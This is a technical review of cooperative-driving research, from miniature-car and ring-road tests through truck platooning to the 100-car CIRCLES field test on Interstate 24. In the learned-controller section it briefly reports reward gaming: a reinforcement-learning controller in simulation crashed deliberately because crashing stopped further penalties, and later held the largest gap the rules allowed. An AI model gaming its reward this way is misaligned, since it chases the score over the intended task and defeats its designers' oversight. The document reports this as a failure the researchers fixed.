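The ring tests changed how one car drove, without any coordination between cars. *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019) describes a test of cooperation between cars, run at the University of Cambridge with 16 model cars at 1:24 scale on a two-lane, U-shaped indoor track. Computers drove every car in both arms of the comparison, so the experiment did not measure the effect of replacing human drivers with machines.

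Twenty seconds into each 200-second run, one car stopped and blocked its lane. Under the "egocentric" policy, each car behind it looked for a safe and worthwhile opening in the other lane, and a queue of up to five cars formed. Under the cooperative policy, a car that wanted to change lanes announced its intended position. Cars behind that position slowed to make room and cars ahead of it sped up, so hardly any queue formed.

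Hyldmar and colleagues ran each policy with normal and aggressive settings. With normal settings, cooperation raised throughput from 0.245 to 0.330 cars per second, or 35%. With aggressive settings, cooperation raised it from 0.277 to 0.393, or 42%, but the 0.393 average had a standard deviation of 0.211, more than half its value. The 35% result is therefore more reliable, although it compares only two runs.

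The policies differed in more than cooperation. When changing lanes, the cooperative cars were also allowed to make the car behind brake about 40% harder, which let them use smaller openings. A fair test of communication would have used the same braking limit for both policies. The egocentric cars were also not wholly selfish, because their lane-changing rule gave some weight to the cars around them. In the "aggressive" setting, it counted a neighbor's loss of acceleration as heavily as the car's own.

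The experiment does support the game-theory point that merging can improve when cars share their planned moves. But conditions were nearly ideal, with a motion-capture system that located every car 100 times a second and no noticeable communication delay. The cars' target speed was also only 0.4 m/s, equivalent to about 35 km/h at full scale, and a blocked lane is an unusually favorable case for cooperative lane changing.

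### From a ring to a highway

Like the simulated ring roads, the Arizona ring had a fixed number of cars and no bottleneck, so its throughput gains would probably be smaller on a real highway.

The controlled car on a ring also steadies the traffic ahead of it, because the cars behind it are the same cars it follows. After a few laps, it no longer needs a large gap. On a highway, waves arrive from traffic that the controlled car has never influenced, and it has to absorb each new one. The cars behind benefit only until another disturbance starts.

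Waves are also far more frequent on the ring than on a real freeway. One wave on a 260-metre circle is equivalent to about six per mile. Ji and colleagues put the figure for the ring experiments at about seven per mile, roughly ten times what is typical on a freeway. If the wave moved backwards at 20 km/h, as in the Japanese tests, each driver on the Arizona ring met it about every 22 seconds. Under these conditions the cars used about twice as much fuel as their average official rating for city driving, and they exceeded that rating even in the best controlled interval. Freeway drivers stop less often, so they have less fuel to save.

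As car-following theory predicts, widely spaced waves also require larger gaps. If the car ahead speeds up smoothly from 0 to 10 m/s and slows back down every 22 seconds, the gap in front of a car holding the average speed varies by about 35 metres. If the waves were ten times as far apart at the same speeds, the gap would vary by about 350 metres. Ji and colleagues report that smoothing can require gaps of up to 320 metres, and that earlier field experiments with large gaps led to cut-ins and tailgating.

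Drivers could not cut in on the single-lane ring. Stern and colleagues acknowledge that lane changes could undo some of the smoothing on a multi-lane road, and call for multi-lane experiments to measure the overall effect.

The ring may also have been barely crowded enough for waves. With 21 cars, the average gap was 7.3 metres, the same as with 28 cars on the Japanese indoor ring, where traffic was sometimes smooth and sometimes jammed. One steady car may be enough to return such traffic to smooth flow, but it might not be enough in denser traffic. The comparison is rough because the two groups of drivers had different instructions.

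Ji and colleagues estimated the possible saving more realistically, using nine weeks of rush-hour speed data from Interstate 24 near Nashville. They reconstructed car journeys and calculated a smoother version of each that took the same time and never fell more than 160 metres behind the original. For passenger cars, smoothing cut carbon dioxide emissions by 10% to 14%, depending on the lane, and the potential reduction for trucks was about twice as large. These estimates assume ideal smoothing within the 160-metre limit and no vehicles cutting in, so a real controller would probably save less.

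One controlled car in 21 is a penetration rate of about 5%, and Stern and colleagues (2019) expect real freeways to need a higher share. The ring tests led to a November 2022 experiment with 100 controlled vehicles on Interstate 24. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, describes it as the largest experiment of its kind on an open highway.

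## Road tests of cooperative cruise control and platoons

Vehicles linked by radio have driven close together on public highways since the 1990s, but usually in groups of two to eight. Tests this small can measure how steadily the vehicles follow, which gaps people accept and how much fuel close following saves. They involve too few vehicles to fill a highway, so the capacity figures reported with them are calculated rather than measured.

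### The 1997 San Diego demonstration

On an automated highway, computers would drive every vehicle in lanes closed to ordinary traffic. The National Automated Highway Systems Consortium, a US research partnership, demonstrated the idea in August 1997 on the carpool lanes of Interstate 15 in San Diego. California PATH's *Vehicle Platooning and Automated Highways* describes eight Buick LeSabres that steered, accelerated and braked themselves while staying 6.5 metres apart at all speeds up to full highway speed. Magnets buried in the road guided the steering. Each car measured the gap ahead by radar, and 50 times a second it received the speed and acceleration of the car in front and the first car in the platoon. The gaps stayed within 10 cm of the target at a steady speed and within 20 cm while the platoon sped up or slowed down.

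PATH calculated that a lane of such platoons, 60 metres apart and travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h), could carry about 5,700 vehicles per hour. This matches the flow at that speed if each eight-car platoon takes up about 146 metres of road, including the gaps between cars and the space to the next platoon. PATH then subtracted a quarter to allow for cars entering and leaving, which left 4,300 vehicles per hour, compared with about 2,000 for human drivers. The demonstration could not test that allowance because the carpool lanes had no ramps along the way.

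The road test included a car leaving and rejoining the platoon. The departing car sent the lead car a request to leave, then it and the car behind it dropped back. After the departing car changed lanes, the others closed the gap, and a mile later it rejoined at the rear. *Design and Experimental Implementation of Longitudinal Control for a Platoon* reports that the platoon ran for several weeks and carried over a thousand passengers.

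PATH also argued that very short gaps make crashes milder, because two cars close together collide before their speeds can differ much. If the car in front brakes 2 m/s² harder than the car behind, they collide with a speed difference of about 10 km/h from a gap of 2 metres and about 18 km/h from 6.5 metres. This protection is weaker at the longer gaps that most later systems use.

### How a CACC string works

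A CACC string, whose cars keep a fixed time gap rather than the platoon's fixed distance, does without the magnets and the closed lanes.

An early report from Liu and colleagues' project lists what a vehicle can broadcast, including its position, speed, acceleration, braking commands, faults and performance limits. Vehicles usually send these messages every tenth of a second. With ordinary ACC, delays add up along a line of cars. If each car takes 1.5 seconds to detect and respond to a change, the fourth starts to respond 4.5 seconds after the first brakes. A CACC car can receive the braking command within a tenth of a second.

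A string of cars can form by chance, whenever a driver with CACC ends up behind a car with a compatible radio. Trucks gain more from deliberately finding partners. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) for Truck Platooning*, which PATH wrote with Volvo, sets out the procedure:

1. The driver switches on ACC, and the system searches for other equipped trucks within radio range.
2. The driver chooses a truck to follow. The system slows that truck, speeds up the one behind and tells the joining driver when to change lanes.
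3. Once the joining truck is directly behind its partner, CACC takes over from ACC, and the driver chooses a gap.
4. If another vehicle cuts in, the truck behind it falls back to a longer ACC gap and leads a separate string. The two strings rejoin when the vehicle leaves.
5. A driver who wants to leave signals and changes lanes, and the trucks behind close the gap.

If messages stop arriving or conflict with the truck's own sensor readings, the truck relies on the sensor and slowly drops back to an ACC gap. At 30 m/s, lengthening the gap from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds adds 15 metres, which takes 15 seconds if the vehicle slows by 1 m/s. A truck also has to keep broadcasting after its driver switches CACC off, because the truck behind still depends on its messages.

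The lead driver also takes on responsibility for the drivers behind, because a driver close behind a trailer can't see debris or a stopped car further ahead. If the lead truck simply swerves around an obstacle, the next driver may see it too late.

### The gaps that drivers choose

*Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues, 2011) describes the road test that supplied the time gaps for PATH's single-lane simulations. Eight men and eight women each drove a car with production ACC as their own for almost two weeks, then made four commutes in a similar car with CACC. On average, the drivers set gaps of 1.54 seconds with ACC and 0.71 seconds with CACC, and Shladover and colleagues put the CACC gap at 45% of the ACC gap.

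That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because the two cars offered different gap settings. The ACC car offered 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds, and the CACC car offered 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. Drivers who used all the settings equally would have averaged 1.63 seconds with ACC and 0.83 seconds with CACC, so the settings alone would produce a ratio of about 50%.

The CACC system started at a gap of 1.1 seconds every time it was switched on, so drivers who wanted a shorter gap had to select it. While following another car, participants spent 57% of the time at 0.6 seconds and 24% at 0.7. Only one of the 16 stayed almost entirely at 1.1 seconds. Men used the shortest setting for 81% of their CACC time and women for 28%, so average gaps in real traffic would depend on who was driving.

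The participants also had some experience with these gaps, since about 35% of their following without cruise control was at gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. CACC might therefore lengthen the gaps of some drivers who follow closely while shortening most others.

Short gaps were easier to accept because a researcher sat in the participant's car and another member of the team drove the car ahead. Nowakowski and colleagues suggest that some participants may have chosen short gaps to keep other cars from cutting in. The participants generally liked both systems but gave no sign that they would pay more for a car with one.

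### Strings of ACC and CACC cars

Milanés, Shladover and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations*, tested whether radio communication steadies a line of cars. They drove four Infiniti M56 sedans on a public highway, first with the factory ACC at its shortest gap of 1.1 seconds and then with their own CACC at 0.6 seconds. The lead car followed a programmed series of increasingly sharp speed changes between 25.5 and 29.5 m/s (92 and 106 km/h).

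With ACC, the disturbance grew. When the lead car braked at 0.1 g (about 1 m/s²), the fourth car was still accelerating, and it then had to brake at 0.3 g. On average, each car braked about 44% harder than the one in front. With CACC, the fourth car braked more gently than the first, even though the gaps were little more than half as long as with ACC. These tests directly support the theory that communication lets cars follow more closely without amplifying waves.

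But the controllers differed too: the ACC used the manufacturer's design, and the CACC used a new one that also received data from the first car in the string. Running the new controller without its radio data would have isolated the effect of communication. The disturbances were also mild, and hardly any radio messages were lost, so the test does not cover emergency braking or a congested radio channel.

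Milanés and colleagues also had a car cut in ahead of a CACC car and leave about 20 seconds later. The CACC car braked, restored its gap and then closed up again, all within a comfortable range of acceleration. For safety, they ran this test at a gap of 1.1 seconds, and the cut-in still reduced it to 0.42 seconds. A gap of 0.6 seconds is only about 17 metres at 65 mph, and *Preferred Following Distance and Performance in an Emergency Event* calculates that a merging car of average length would have less than 6 metres to spare at either end.

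### Mixed platoons on European motorways

From 2009 to 2012, the European Commission funded SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment), which aimed to run platoons among ordinary traffic without changing the road. A professional driver drove the lead truck, and a second truck and three Volvo cars followed it automatically. In May 2012, ABI Research's *Successful Platooning in Spain* (2012) reported a run of over 200 km on a public motorway near Barcelona, at about 85 km/h with 6-metre gaps. By September, Volvo had shortened the cars' gaps to 4 metres at about 55 mph (89 km/h), according to FleetOwner's *Volvo calls European road train project a success* (2012).

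*Making the Best Out of Aerodynamics* (2013), a paper on SARTRE's fuel tests, predicted that the technology could be ready for production by 2020. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Periodic Report Summary 2*, estimates that platooning could save up to 2.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year for a truck and up to 0.1 tonnes for a car. That is roughly 1,050 litres of diesel for the truck and about 40 litres of petrol for the car. SARTRE expected following vehicles to pay the lead vehicle, which was a problem for car owners because they would save at most about $40 worth of petrol a year. Their main benefit would have been free time on the journey.

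Road operators who saw the platoon worried about merging. Two trucks and three cars driving close together in the slow lane can block an entrance ramp, and drivers joining the motorway may have to cut into the platoon. The operators also pointed out that roadside barriers might not withstand several vehicles hitting them in quick succession.

### Truck platoons and fuel

Trucks have the strongest financial reason to platoon because they travel long distances and face a lot of air resistance. In 2016, six European manufacturers drove truck platoons to the Netherlands in the European Truck Platooning Challenge. Peloton Technology, a Californian company, developed a system that linked two trucks by radio while both drivers continued to steer.

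Trucks that follow each other closely save fuel by reducing air resistance, regardless of surrounding traffic. The Dutch research organization TNO (2021) cites average savings of up to 16% across all the trucks in a platoon, based mainly on experiments. In a Canadian test, three trucks used 5.2% to 7.8% less fuel in a platoon than when driving separately.

These savings are smaller on real trips because trucks do not stay in formation all the time. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2023), in *Final evaluation report on vehicle data*, tracked two trucks between Venlo and the port of Rotterdam on 20 days from June to September 2022. On some trips both trucks used ordinary ACC, and on others the second truck used CACC.

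| Measure | ACC trips | CACC trips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trip time in the intended mode | 90% | 72% |
| Median length of an activation | 4.6 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Median, ignoring activations under a minute | 7.3 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Activations lasting over 10 minutes | 35% | 4% |

Some of the very short CACC activations may have been failed attempts to switch it on, but CACC still ended sooner even after Hogema and colleagues excluded them. Vehicles cutting in between the trucks caused 16% of the endings, and drivers missing a prompt to confirm that they were alert caused 15%. The cause of more than half is unknown. On the part of the route with the most tunnels and ramps, CACC was active only about 60% of the time. If trucks save 7% of their fuel in formation but spend 72% of the trip in formation, they save 5% over the whole trip, before counting any fuel they burn to catch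 up.

In this trial, the second truck burned 6% more fuel and emitted 36% more nitrogen oxides with CACC than with ACC at the same 1.5-second gap. Its CACC controller made frequent small speed corrections to hold the gap precisely, which used more energy than it saved. A controller designed for fuel economy could do better, but the result shows that following more accurately does not necessarily save fuel.

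Trucks must also find partners. The early report from Liu and colleagues' project reviews a study that used the actual movements of 7,500 trucks over 24 hours. Coordinating all of them could have saved up to 9% of their fuel, but the saving fell to 1.2% when the study paired only trucks that started within 5 km of each other. Freight companies interviewed for CHAUFFEUR, a 1990s European project, were unwilling to change their routes to join another company's trucks and worried about revealing those routes to competitors.

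Daimler Trucks gave similar reasons when it turned away from platooning in January 2019. After several years of American tests, it said the fuel savings were smaller than expected even in ideal conditions, and shrank further when separated trucks had to accelerate to rejoin the platoon. It saw no business case for platooning new, streamlined trucks on long-distance American routes. Peloton closed in 2021.

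By a rough calculation, platooning saved little money while every truck still had a driver. A truck that burns 30 litres per 100 km at 80 km/h uses 24 litres an hour, so a 7% fuel saving is worth about $1.70 an hour at $1 a litre. Removing the driver from the second truck would save far more, but it would require a truck that can handle failures and cut-ins alone. Japan's Energy ITS project, which built a four-truck automated platoon, ended in 2013 without a clear route to market, partly because that level of automation needed backups for every major component.

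Some work on platooning continues. In 2025, Ohio and Indiana began a project on Interstate 70 in which a logistics company hauls freight with two linked trucks, each of which still has a driver.

### Little evidence on congestion

These fuel savings do not show that platoons relieve congestion. Hogema and colleagues left most congested driving, about 4% of the recorded situations, out of their analysis of driving behavior. They found that ACC and CACC held speeds and gaps more steadily than human drivers, which might smooth traffic, but they did not measure the effect on the vehicles behind.

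The capacity gain from pairing trucks is probably small. A lane carrying 2,000 vehicles per hour at 80 km/h, one in ten of them a truck, holds 25 vehicles per kilometre, including 2.5 trucks. If the trucks travel in pairs 10 metres apart instead of 1.5 seconds apart, each pair frees about 23 metres of road. That is 29 metres per kilometre, or 3%, and the gain could easily disappear if the longer formations disrupt merging.

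A large effect on capacity would therefore have to come from cars, and no road test has used enough CACC cars to measure such an effect. The tests support two assumptions behind the simulated gains, that some drivers will accept gaps of about 0.7 seconds and that a short string of cars can hold such gaps steadily. They don't show what happens when thousands of these cars merge, exit and change lanes.

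### Radios, standards and liability

The main practical obstacle for cars in 2026 is that few carry a radio to communicate with other vehicles. In late 2016, the US road safety regulator proposed requiring these radios in all new cars, which would have solved the problem over time, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

The radio standard has also changed. The CACC tests by Milanés and colleagues used Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi, in a band near 5.9 GHz. The US Federal Communications Commission had set aside 75 MHz there for vehicles in 1999. In 2020 it reassigned 45 MHz of that to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and for the rest it chose C-V2X, a system derived from mobile phone technology. Its final rules, from November 2024, require DSRC use to end within about two years. Radios for one system can't receive the other's messages, so American test vehicles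 with DSRC radios need new ones.

China reserved 20 MHz for the cellular system in 2018. Europe has left the choice open. In 2019, EU governments rejected a rule that would have favored Wi-Fi-based radios, and Volkswagen began fitting one to the Golf. A manufacturer that sells worldwide therefore can't rely on a single radio.

Even cars with the same radio need to agree on what to send and how to respond. A basic safety message reports a car's position and speed, but a car following closely also benefits from knowing what the car in front is about to do. Eleven manufacturers jointly studied whether CACC was feasible in 2014 and 2015, according to CAMP's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Final Report* (2023). The early report from Liu and colleagues' project predicted that agreement would be difficult because manufacturers control speed in substantially different ways. Milanés and colleagues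 recall that unreliable communication was one of the main problems at a 2011 cooperative driving competition in the Netherlands, where nine teams brought their own vehicles.

Close following also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a crash. With ordinary ACC, the driver behind is expected to keep a safe distance and can usually see why the car ahead is braking. At a 0.6-second gap, a driver has little time to take over if the system fails, and the cause may be a late message from another manufacturer's car. The driver, either manufacturer or the radio supplier might then be at fault. Manufacturers could limit this risk by offering longer gaps, but they would give up much of the extra capacity that makes CACC attractive.

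## The 100-vehicle experiment on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars were meant to damp stop-and-go waves for the ordinary drivers around them, as a single car had done on the ring in Arizona. They did not try to follow other vehicles closely. Each car exchanged data only with a central server, over the mobile phone network, so it did not need the vehicle-to-vehicle radios that CACC and platoons rely on.

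The CIRCLES consortium ran the test and named it the MegaVanderTest. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, the consortium's members were Vanderbilt, UC Berkeley, Temple University and Rutgers University–Camden, and they worked with Nissan and the Tennessee Department of Transportation. CIRCLES's project page, *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, lists two goals for the test, saving fuel by smoothing traffic waves and raising throughput at bottlenecks. The published field results concern the first goal.

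### Cars, drivers and cameras

*Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of preparation. Nearly all the cars were Nissan Rogues. The team fitted each one with a small computer, a mobile hotspot and a custom circuit board that could change the settings of the factory ACC, but a human driver always steered.

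The cars drove towards Nashville with the rush-hour traffic, then turned round and came back for another pass. The team first planned a single loop, but it would have sent about 176 controlled cars an hour through each set of traffic lights at the ends. At one of those lights, only 355 vehicles an hour normally turned left. To avoid creating a new queue, the team split the fleet between two overlapping loops of about 7 miles each way. Two-thirds of the drivers stayed in lane 2 or 3, and the rest stayed in lane 4, the rightmost. None used the carpool lane on the left or changed lanes within the test section.

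Drivers had four instructions, in order of priority: stay safe, follow the route, switch on the cruise control on the way into Nashville when it was safe, and stay in the assigned lane. The first cars left at 6:00 each morning so that most would be in place by 7:30. Over five days, the fleet covered 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours of driving, an average of about 22 mph.

The team chose this road because it has regular stop-and-go traffic and an unusually good measuring system, I-24 MOTION. The system has 276 high-resolution cameras on 40 poles along 4.2 miles (6.8 km) of the interstate. The poles are 34 to 41 metres high, so tall vehicles seldom hide others from view. Software finds the vehicles in the video, joins each vehicle's path across cameras, and corrects physically impossible movements. The researchers could therefore track the drivers behind the test vehicles, whereas most earlier road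 tests recorded only the test vehicles themselves.

### How large a share of the traffic they made up

Published penetration rates for the experiment range from 1% to about 5%, but the higher ones come from simulations. Ameli and colleagues' method estimates the real share from how often each car returns. A car that completes its loop in 42 minutes passes a given point heading towards Nashville 1.43 times an hour, so 100 such cars make 143 passes an hour. If three lanes each carry 1,600 to 2,000 vehicles per hour, those passes are 2.4% to 3.0% of their traffic. The calculation excludes the carpool lane because no controlled car used it. Including it at the same flow would lower the share to about 2%.

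This agrees with *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, which gives an expected rate of 1% to 3%, or 30 to 100 human-driven cars for each controlled one. The 4% and 5% rates come from *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, in which Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) tested trained controllers in simulation. Controlled cars therefore made up a smaller share of traffic on the road than in those simulations.

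### The central planner

The control system has two layers. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), a central program called the Speed Planner sends target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car overrides the factory adaptive cruise control to follow those speeds. The cars report their observations to the server but do not communicate with one another.

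The planner receives average speeds from INRIX, a commercial service, for stretches of road that are mostly 500 to 800 metres long. These averages combine all lanes and arrive about three minutes late. A wave moving backwards at 20 km/h travels a kilometre in that time, so it has usually moved into a different stretch by the time the planner receives the data. The planner therefore combines the INRIX data with reports from the controlled cars to predict how the traffic will develop.

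It then looks for speeds that would slow cars before they reach a congested area and spread them more evenly along the road. Ideally, density would settle near the level at which flow is highest. This resembles the variable speed limits on the same road, except that only the controlled cars receive the instruction, and other drivers respond to the car in front of them.

### The learned controller

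Most of the fleet used a controller trained by reinforcement learning. On a Nissan Rogue, it can change only the two settings that a driver would normally choose: the maximum speed and the following gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). It cannot operate the accelerator or brakes directly. The controller isn't given the distance to the car ahead, only whether there is one within about 80 metres. The factory system still measures that distance and slows the car when necessary.

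This gave the team less control over each car but let them use nearly 100 vehicles instead of a few. After feedback from drivers, they also limited how much the speed setting could differ from the car's recent speed, and kept the setting between 20 and 73 mph. In traffic below 20 mph, the speed setting therefore can't slow the car, and the controller can adjust only the gap.

Jang and colleagues trained the controller in a single-lane simulator. The first car replays the speeds that an instrumented car recorded on I-24, the controlled car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow behind. The controller receives a score at every step:

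score = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄P

Here, a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed and v_target is the planner's target speed. E is the average fuel use of the controlled car and the drivers behind it, and P is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each term.

Several earlier scoring rules failed. Under the first, the simulated car opened very large gaps and crashed, because crashing prevented further penalties. The second sometimes saved fuel for the controlled car but not for traffic as a whole. Other drivers saved fuel only when the researchers included those drivers' fuel use in the score. The controller then held the largest gap allowed, so the next version added a penalty for long gaps. The final design uses one neural network below 60 mph and another above it, because the low-speed network slowed free-flowing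 traffic by more than a quarter in simulation.

### The explicit controller

A Toyota RAV4 in the fleet used a different controller, which follows equations written by engineers. Unlike the Rogues, this car accepts acceleration commands. The controller calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest.

One keeps the car slow enough to stop if the leader brakes as hard as it can. The highest safe speed is

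v_safe = √(2b(s − s₀ + v_lead² / 2b_lead))

where s is the gap, s₀ a safety distance, v_lead the leader's speed, and b and b_lead the strongest braking of the two cars. With a gap of 25 metres, a safety distance of 5 metres, a leader at 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s² for both cars, the limit is 17.3 m/s.

Another acceleration brings the car towards a target speed. If no data arrive from the planner, the target is the leader's average speed over about the length of one wave, plus extra speed to catch up when the gap grows. The remaining acceleration is the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision if the leader kept slowing at the same rate until it stopped.

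In road tests, the radar sometimes lost the car ahead on a bend or hill, or when that car was too far away. The equations had not covered this problem. If the controller kept using the last speed measured, it could underestimate the speed of traffic, drive too slowly and stay out of radar range indefinitely. The team therefore let the assumed gap grow while the signal was missing, so that the car would gradually speed up and detect the car ahead again.

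### One car and one wave

The most detailed result so far comes from the RAV4, which drove 9.33 km in lane 3 between 8:10 and 8:50 on Wednesday 16 November. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* analyses how it passed through a single traffic wave.

The speeds of cars up to 1,400 metres ahead had a variance of 19.6 m²/s². For cars up to 400 metres behind, the variance was 9.4 m²/s², or 52% lower. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was 31% lower (3.1 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s). The reductions of 50% to 81% on the Arizona ring were also in standard deviation, so they should be compared with the 31%.

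The effect also depends on how far one looks. The table compares equal distances ahead of and behind the controlled car.

| Distance ahead and behind | Difference in speed variance behind the car |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −74% |
| 400 m | −66% |
| 600 m | −62% |
| 800 m | −46% |
| 1,000 m | −23% |
| 1,200 m | −10% |
| 1,400 m | +5% |

Speed oscillations reappeared about 600 metres behind the car. The article's introduction reports a 50% reduction over 1,400 metres, but its detailed results show that traffic behind the car was no smoother than traffic ahead over that distance.

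If each controlled car smoothed traffic over 600 metres, much of the road would be left uncovered at the experiment's penetration rate. With 40 vehicles per kilometre of lane and one in 50 controlled, the controlled cars would be 1.25 km apart on average, so each would smooth about half the distance to the next. The covered share would be 72% at 3% penetration and 24% at 1%. These estimates assume even spacing, although traffic lights at the ends of the loops could bunch the cars together. A similar estimate follows from Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), which puts the influence of one car at up to 20 vehicles around it.

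Judging from the plotted vehicle paths, the controlled car, a RAV4, seems to have smoothed the traffic behind it. It held a steady speed while the vehicles ahead stopped and started, and the drivers behind it also kept a fairly steady speed. In lane 1, which had no controlled cars, the stop-and-go wave continued through the whole section. The RAV4 eventually caught up with the slowest part of the wave and had to slow down too, but even there, speed variance fell from 1.73 m²/s² ahead of it to 1.08 m²/s² behind it.

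But one wave can't show how often this would happen. Waves grow and fade without any controlled car, and the drivers behind the RAV4 reached the wave later and at a different place from those ahead. Lane 1 is a weak comparison because it is the carpool lane. Other controlled cars were on the road that morning, and some may have affected the same traffic. Comparing many waves, with and without control, would separate the car's effect from these other possible explanations.

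It is also unclear how much of the smoothing required automation. The controller could engage only above 20 mph, and a close cut-in or hard braking ahead could switch it off. If traffic was then too slow for it to restart, the driver followed its commands manually while a researcher in the passenger seat read them aloud from a computer. The RAV4 was then a human-driven car, much like the trained driver's car in Arizona.

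### Fuel savings in simulation and on the road

The learned controller's reported savings are much smaller on the road than in simulation. In a comparison of smoothing methods, Ji and colleagues list 12% to 16% for the field test and 35% for simulation, citing Jang and colleagues. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of an account by the Berkeley team, gives field savings of 15% to 20% around the controlled cars. If half the traffic was close enough to save that much and the rest saved nothing, the saving for the whole road would be 7.5% to 10%.

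In Jang and colleagues' main simulated comparison, the result depends heavily on the traffic. The table gives the simulated results with 4% of cars controlled, for the combination of two networks used in the road test. Where a cell has two figures, they are for two versions of the planner.

| Simulated traffic | Average speed without control | Change in fuel use | Change in throughput | Change in average speed |
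|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 12 mph | −3% | +15% | +9% |
| Moving wave | 40 mph | −17% or −23% | +2% or +3% | −2% |
| Free flow | 72 mph | About 0 | About +1.5% | About 0 |

No controller in this comparison saves 35% in any of the three conditions, so that figure probably comes from a different simulation. The field savings look about right for a road with mixed traffic conditions when compared with this table, though they look disappointing next to 35%. In two other simulated examples, the learned controllers improved fuel economy by 9% and 13%.

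There are still good reasons to expect smaller benefits on a real road than in simulation. The simulations had more controlled cars than the experiment, and their human drivers all followed one formula, with settings that make waves grow. The simulator has only one lane, although the researchers added a model of lane changing to test the controllers. A real driver who moves into the gap ahead of a controlled car takes some of the space that car needs to absorb a wave. Ji and colleagues list a similar decline for an older method, which saved 34% when researchers applied it to recorded traffic and 20% in a small test on urban roads.

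Ji and colleagues list the field figure under the consortium's own energy model, so it is also a calculation. Real engines use fuel unevenly as they change gear, so a model of one particular car may show lower fuel use with small speed changes than at a constant speed. The CIRCLES model averages out these jumps and is designed to give the lowest fuel use when a car holds its speed. That is reasonable for traffic made up of many different cars, but it means smoother speeds save fuel in the model almost by definition. The scanner readings from the Arizona cars were more direct evidence.

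### No measured gain in throughput or travel time

The experiment has not shown that controlled cars shorten trips or let more vehicles through. Ameli and colleagues name fuel use, speed variation and braking frequency as the key measures, and report no change in throughput or travel time. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* measures only speed variance. The throughput gains in the table above come from simulation.

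The simulated 15% gain at the bottleneck is weak evidence for a real one. The baseline was 525 vehicles per hour in the lane, about a quarter of what a freeway lane can carry. Nearly all the controllers tested there, including the network designed for high speeds, raised throughput by 9% to 15%, so the gain may come more from the scenario than from how well a controller smooths traffic. Because the first car replays a recorded trip, the controlled cars can't help anyone ahead of them get through the bottleneck sooner. For a moving wave, where the fuel savings were largest, throughput rose by only 2% to 3% and average speed fell slightly.

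A gain of that size would have been hard to detect in the experiment. The test cars added about 2% to 3% to the traffic in their lanes, and on a road near capacity, extra cars lengthen the queue. The researchers found beforehand in simulations that 100 extra cars would not significantly affect traffic, even if people drove them normally. But a small increase in delay from the added cars could still cancel a small gain from smoothing.

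Comparing the test week with an ordinary week is also not enough, because demand, weather and crashes change from day to day and there were only five days of testing. The team also adjusted the control software between days, so the days were not repeats of the same test. A more convincing design would keep all 100 cars on the road and switch their controllers on and off in random order, for periods long enough for the traffic to respond. The fleet would then add the same number of cars in both conditions, and the cameras could measure flow, travel time and speed variation in each. In the MegaVanderTest, drivers instead switched the system on whenever they were heading towards Nashville and it was safe.

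### What ideal smoothing could save

In a 2026 benchmark for judging the field results, Ji and colleagues estimated that passenger cars on this road could cut fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions by 10% to 14%. Their data cover weekday mornings from 6:00 to 10:00 between 17 May and 19 July 2024. After excluding holidays and days with unusual disruptions, they had 40 days and more than 500,000 trips to analyse.

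These are reconstructed trips rather than the paths of individual cars. The camera data give the average speed in each 32-metre stretch of lane over each 4-second interval. A computer then adds an imaginary car to the lane every 4 seconds and moves it at the speed of the traffic around it.

For each trip, an optimisation program looks for the smoothest alternative. It minimises the squared differences between the car's speed and its average speed for the trip, plus a penalty for uneven acceleration. The alternative must also meet these conditions:

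- It starts and finishes at the same places and times as the original, with the same speed at each end.
- It never gets ahead of the original trip, since that could mean driving through the car in front.
- It never falls more than a set distance behind the original.
- The car never reverses, and its acceleration and braking stay within realistic limits.

A constant speed would use the least fuel but would usually break the second or third condition. One typical trip in the data covers 3.93 miles in 772 seconds, an average of 18 mph, and passes through eight waves. A car holding 18 mph from the start would run into stopped traffic at some points and fall far behind at others. The program finds the trip that uses the least fuel while meeting the conditions. Because the problem is convex, the search cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

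The 10% to 14% saving applies when the car may fall up to 0.1 mile (160 metres) behind. Under the same limit, passenger cars' nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 29% to 36%. Heavy vehicles benefited more because they need more energy to get moving again. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 26% for short-haul tractor-trailers and 32% for single-unit trucks, compared with 11% for a passenger car. Trucks also tend to use the right-hand lanes, where smoothing saved more than in the left-hand lanes.

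Cars can get much of the benefit with only a little extra room. A limit of 32 metres gave passenger cars savings of 6% to 11%, and on one trip, doubling the limit from 160 to 320 metres raised the saving only from 11.3% to 13.9%. This is a good sign for controllers like the one on the Nissans, which can't open very large gaps without tempting other drivers to move in.

Savings were smallest in the worst congestion. On 6 June, when a crash or other incident closed several lanes downstream, ideal smoothing would have saved 2.5%. On the best days, which had few severe waves, it would have saved about 17%, with some of the saving coming from steadier driving before and between waves. In very slow traffic, the stops last too long for a gap of 160 metres to absorb, so a controller would help more by acting while a wave is still small.

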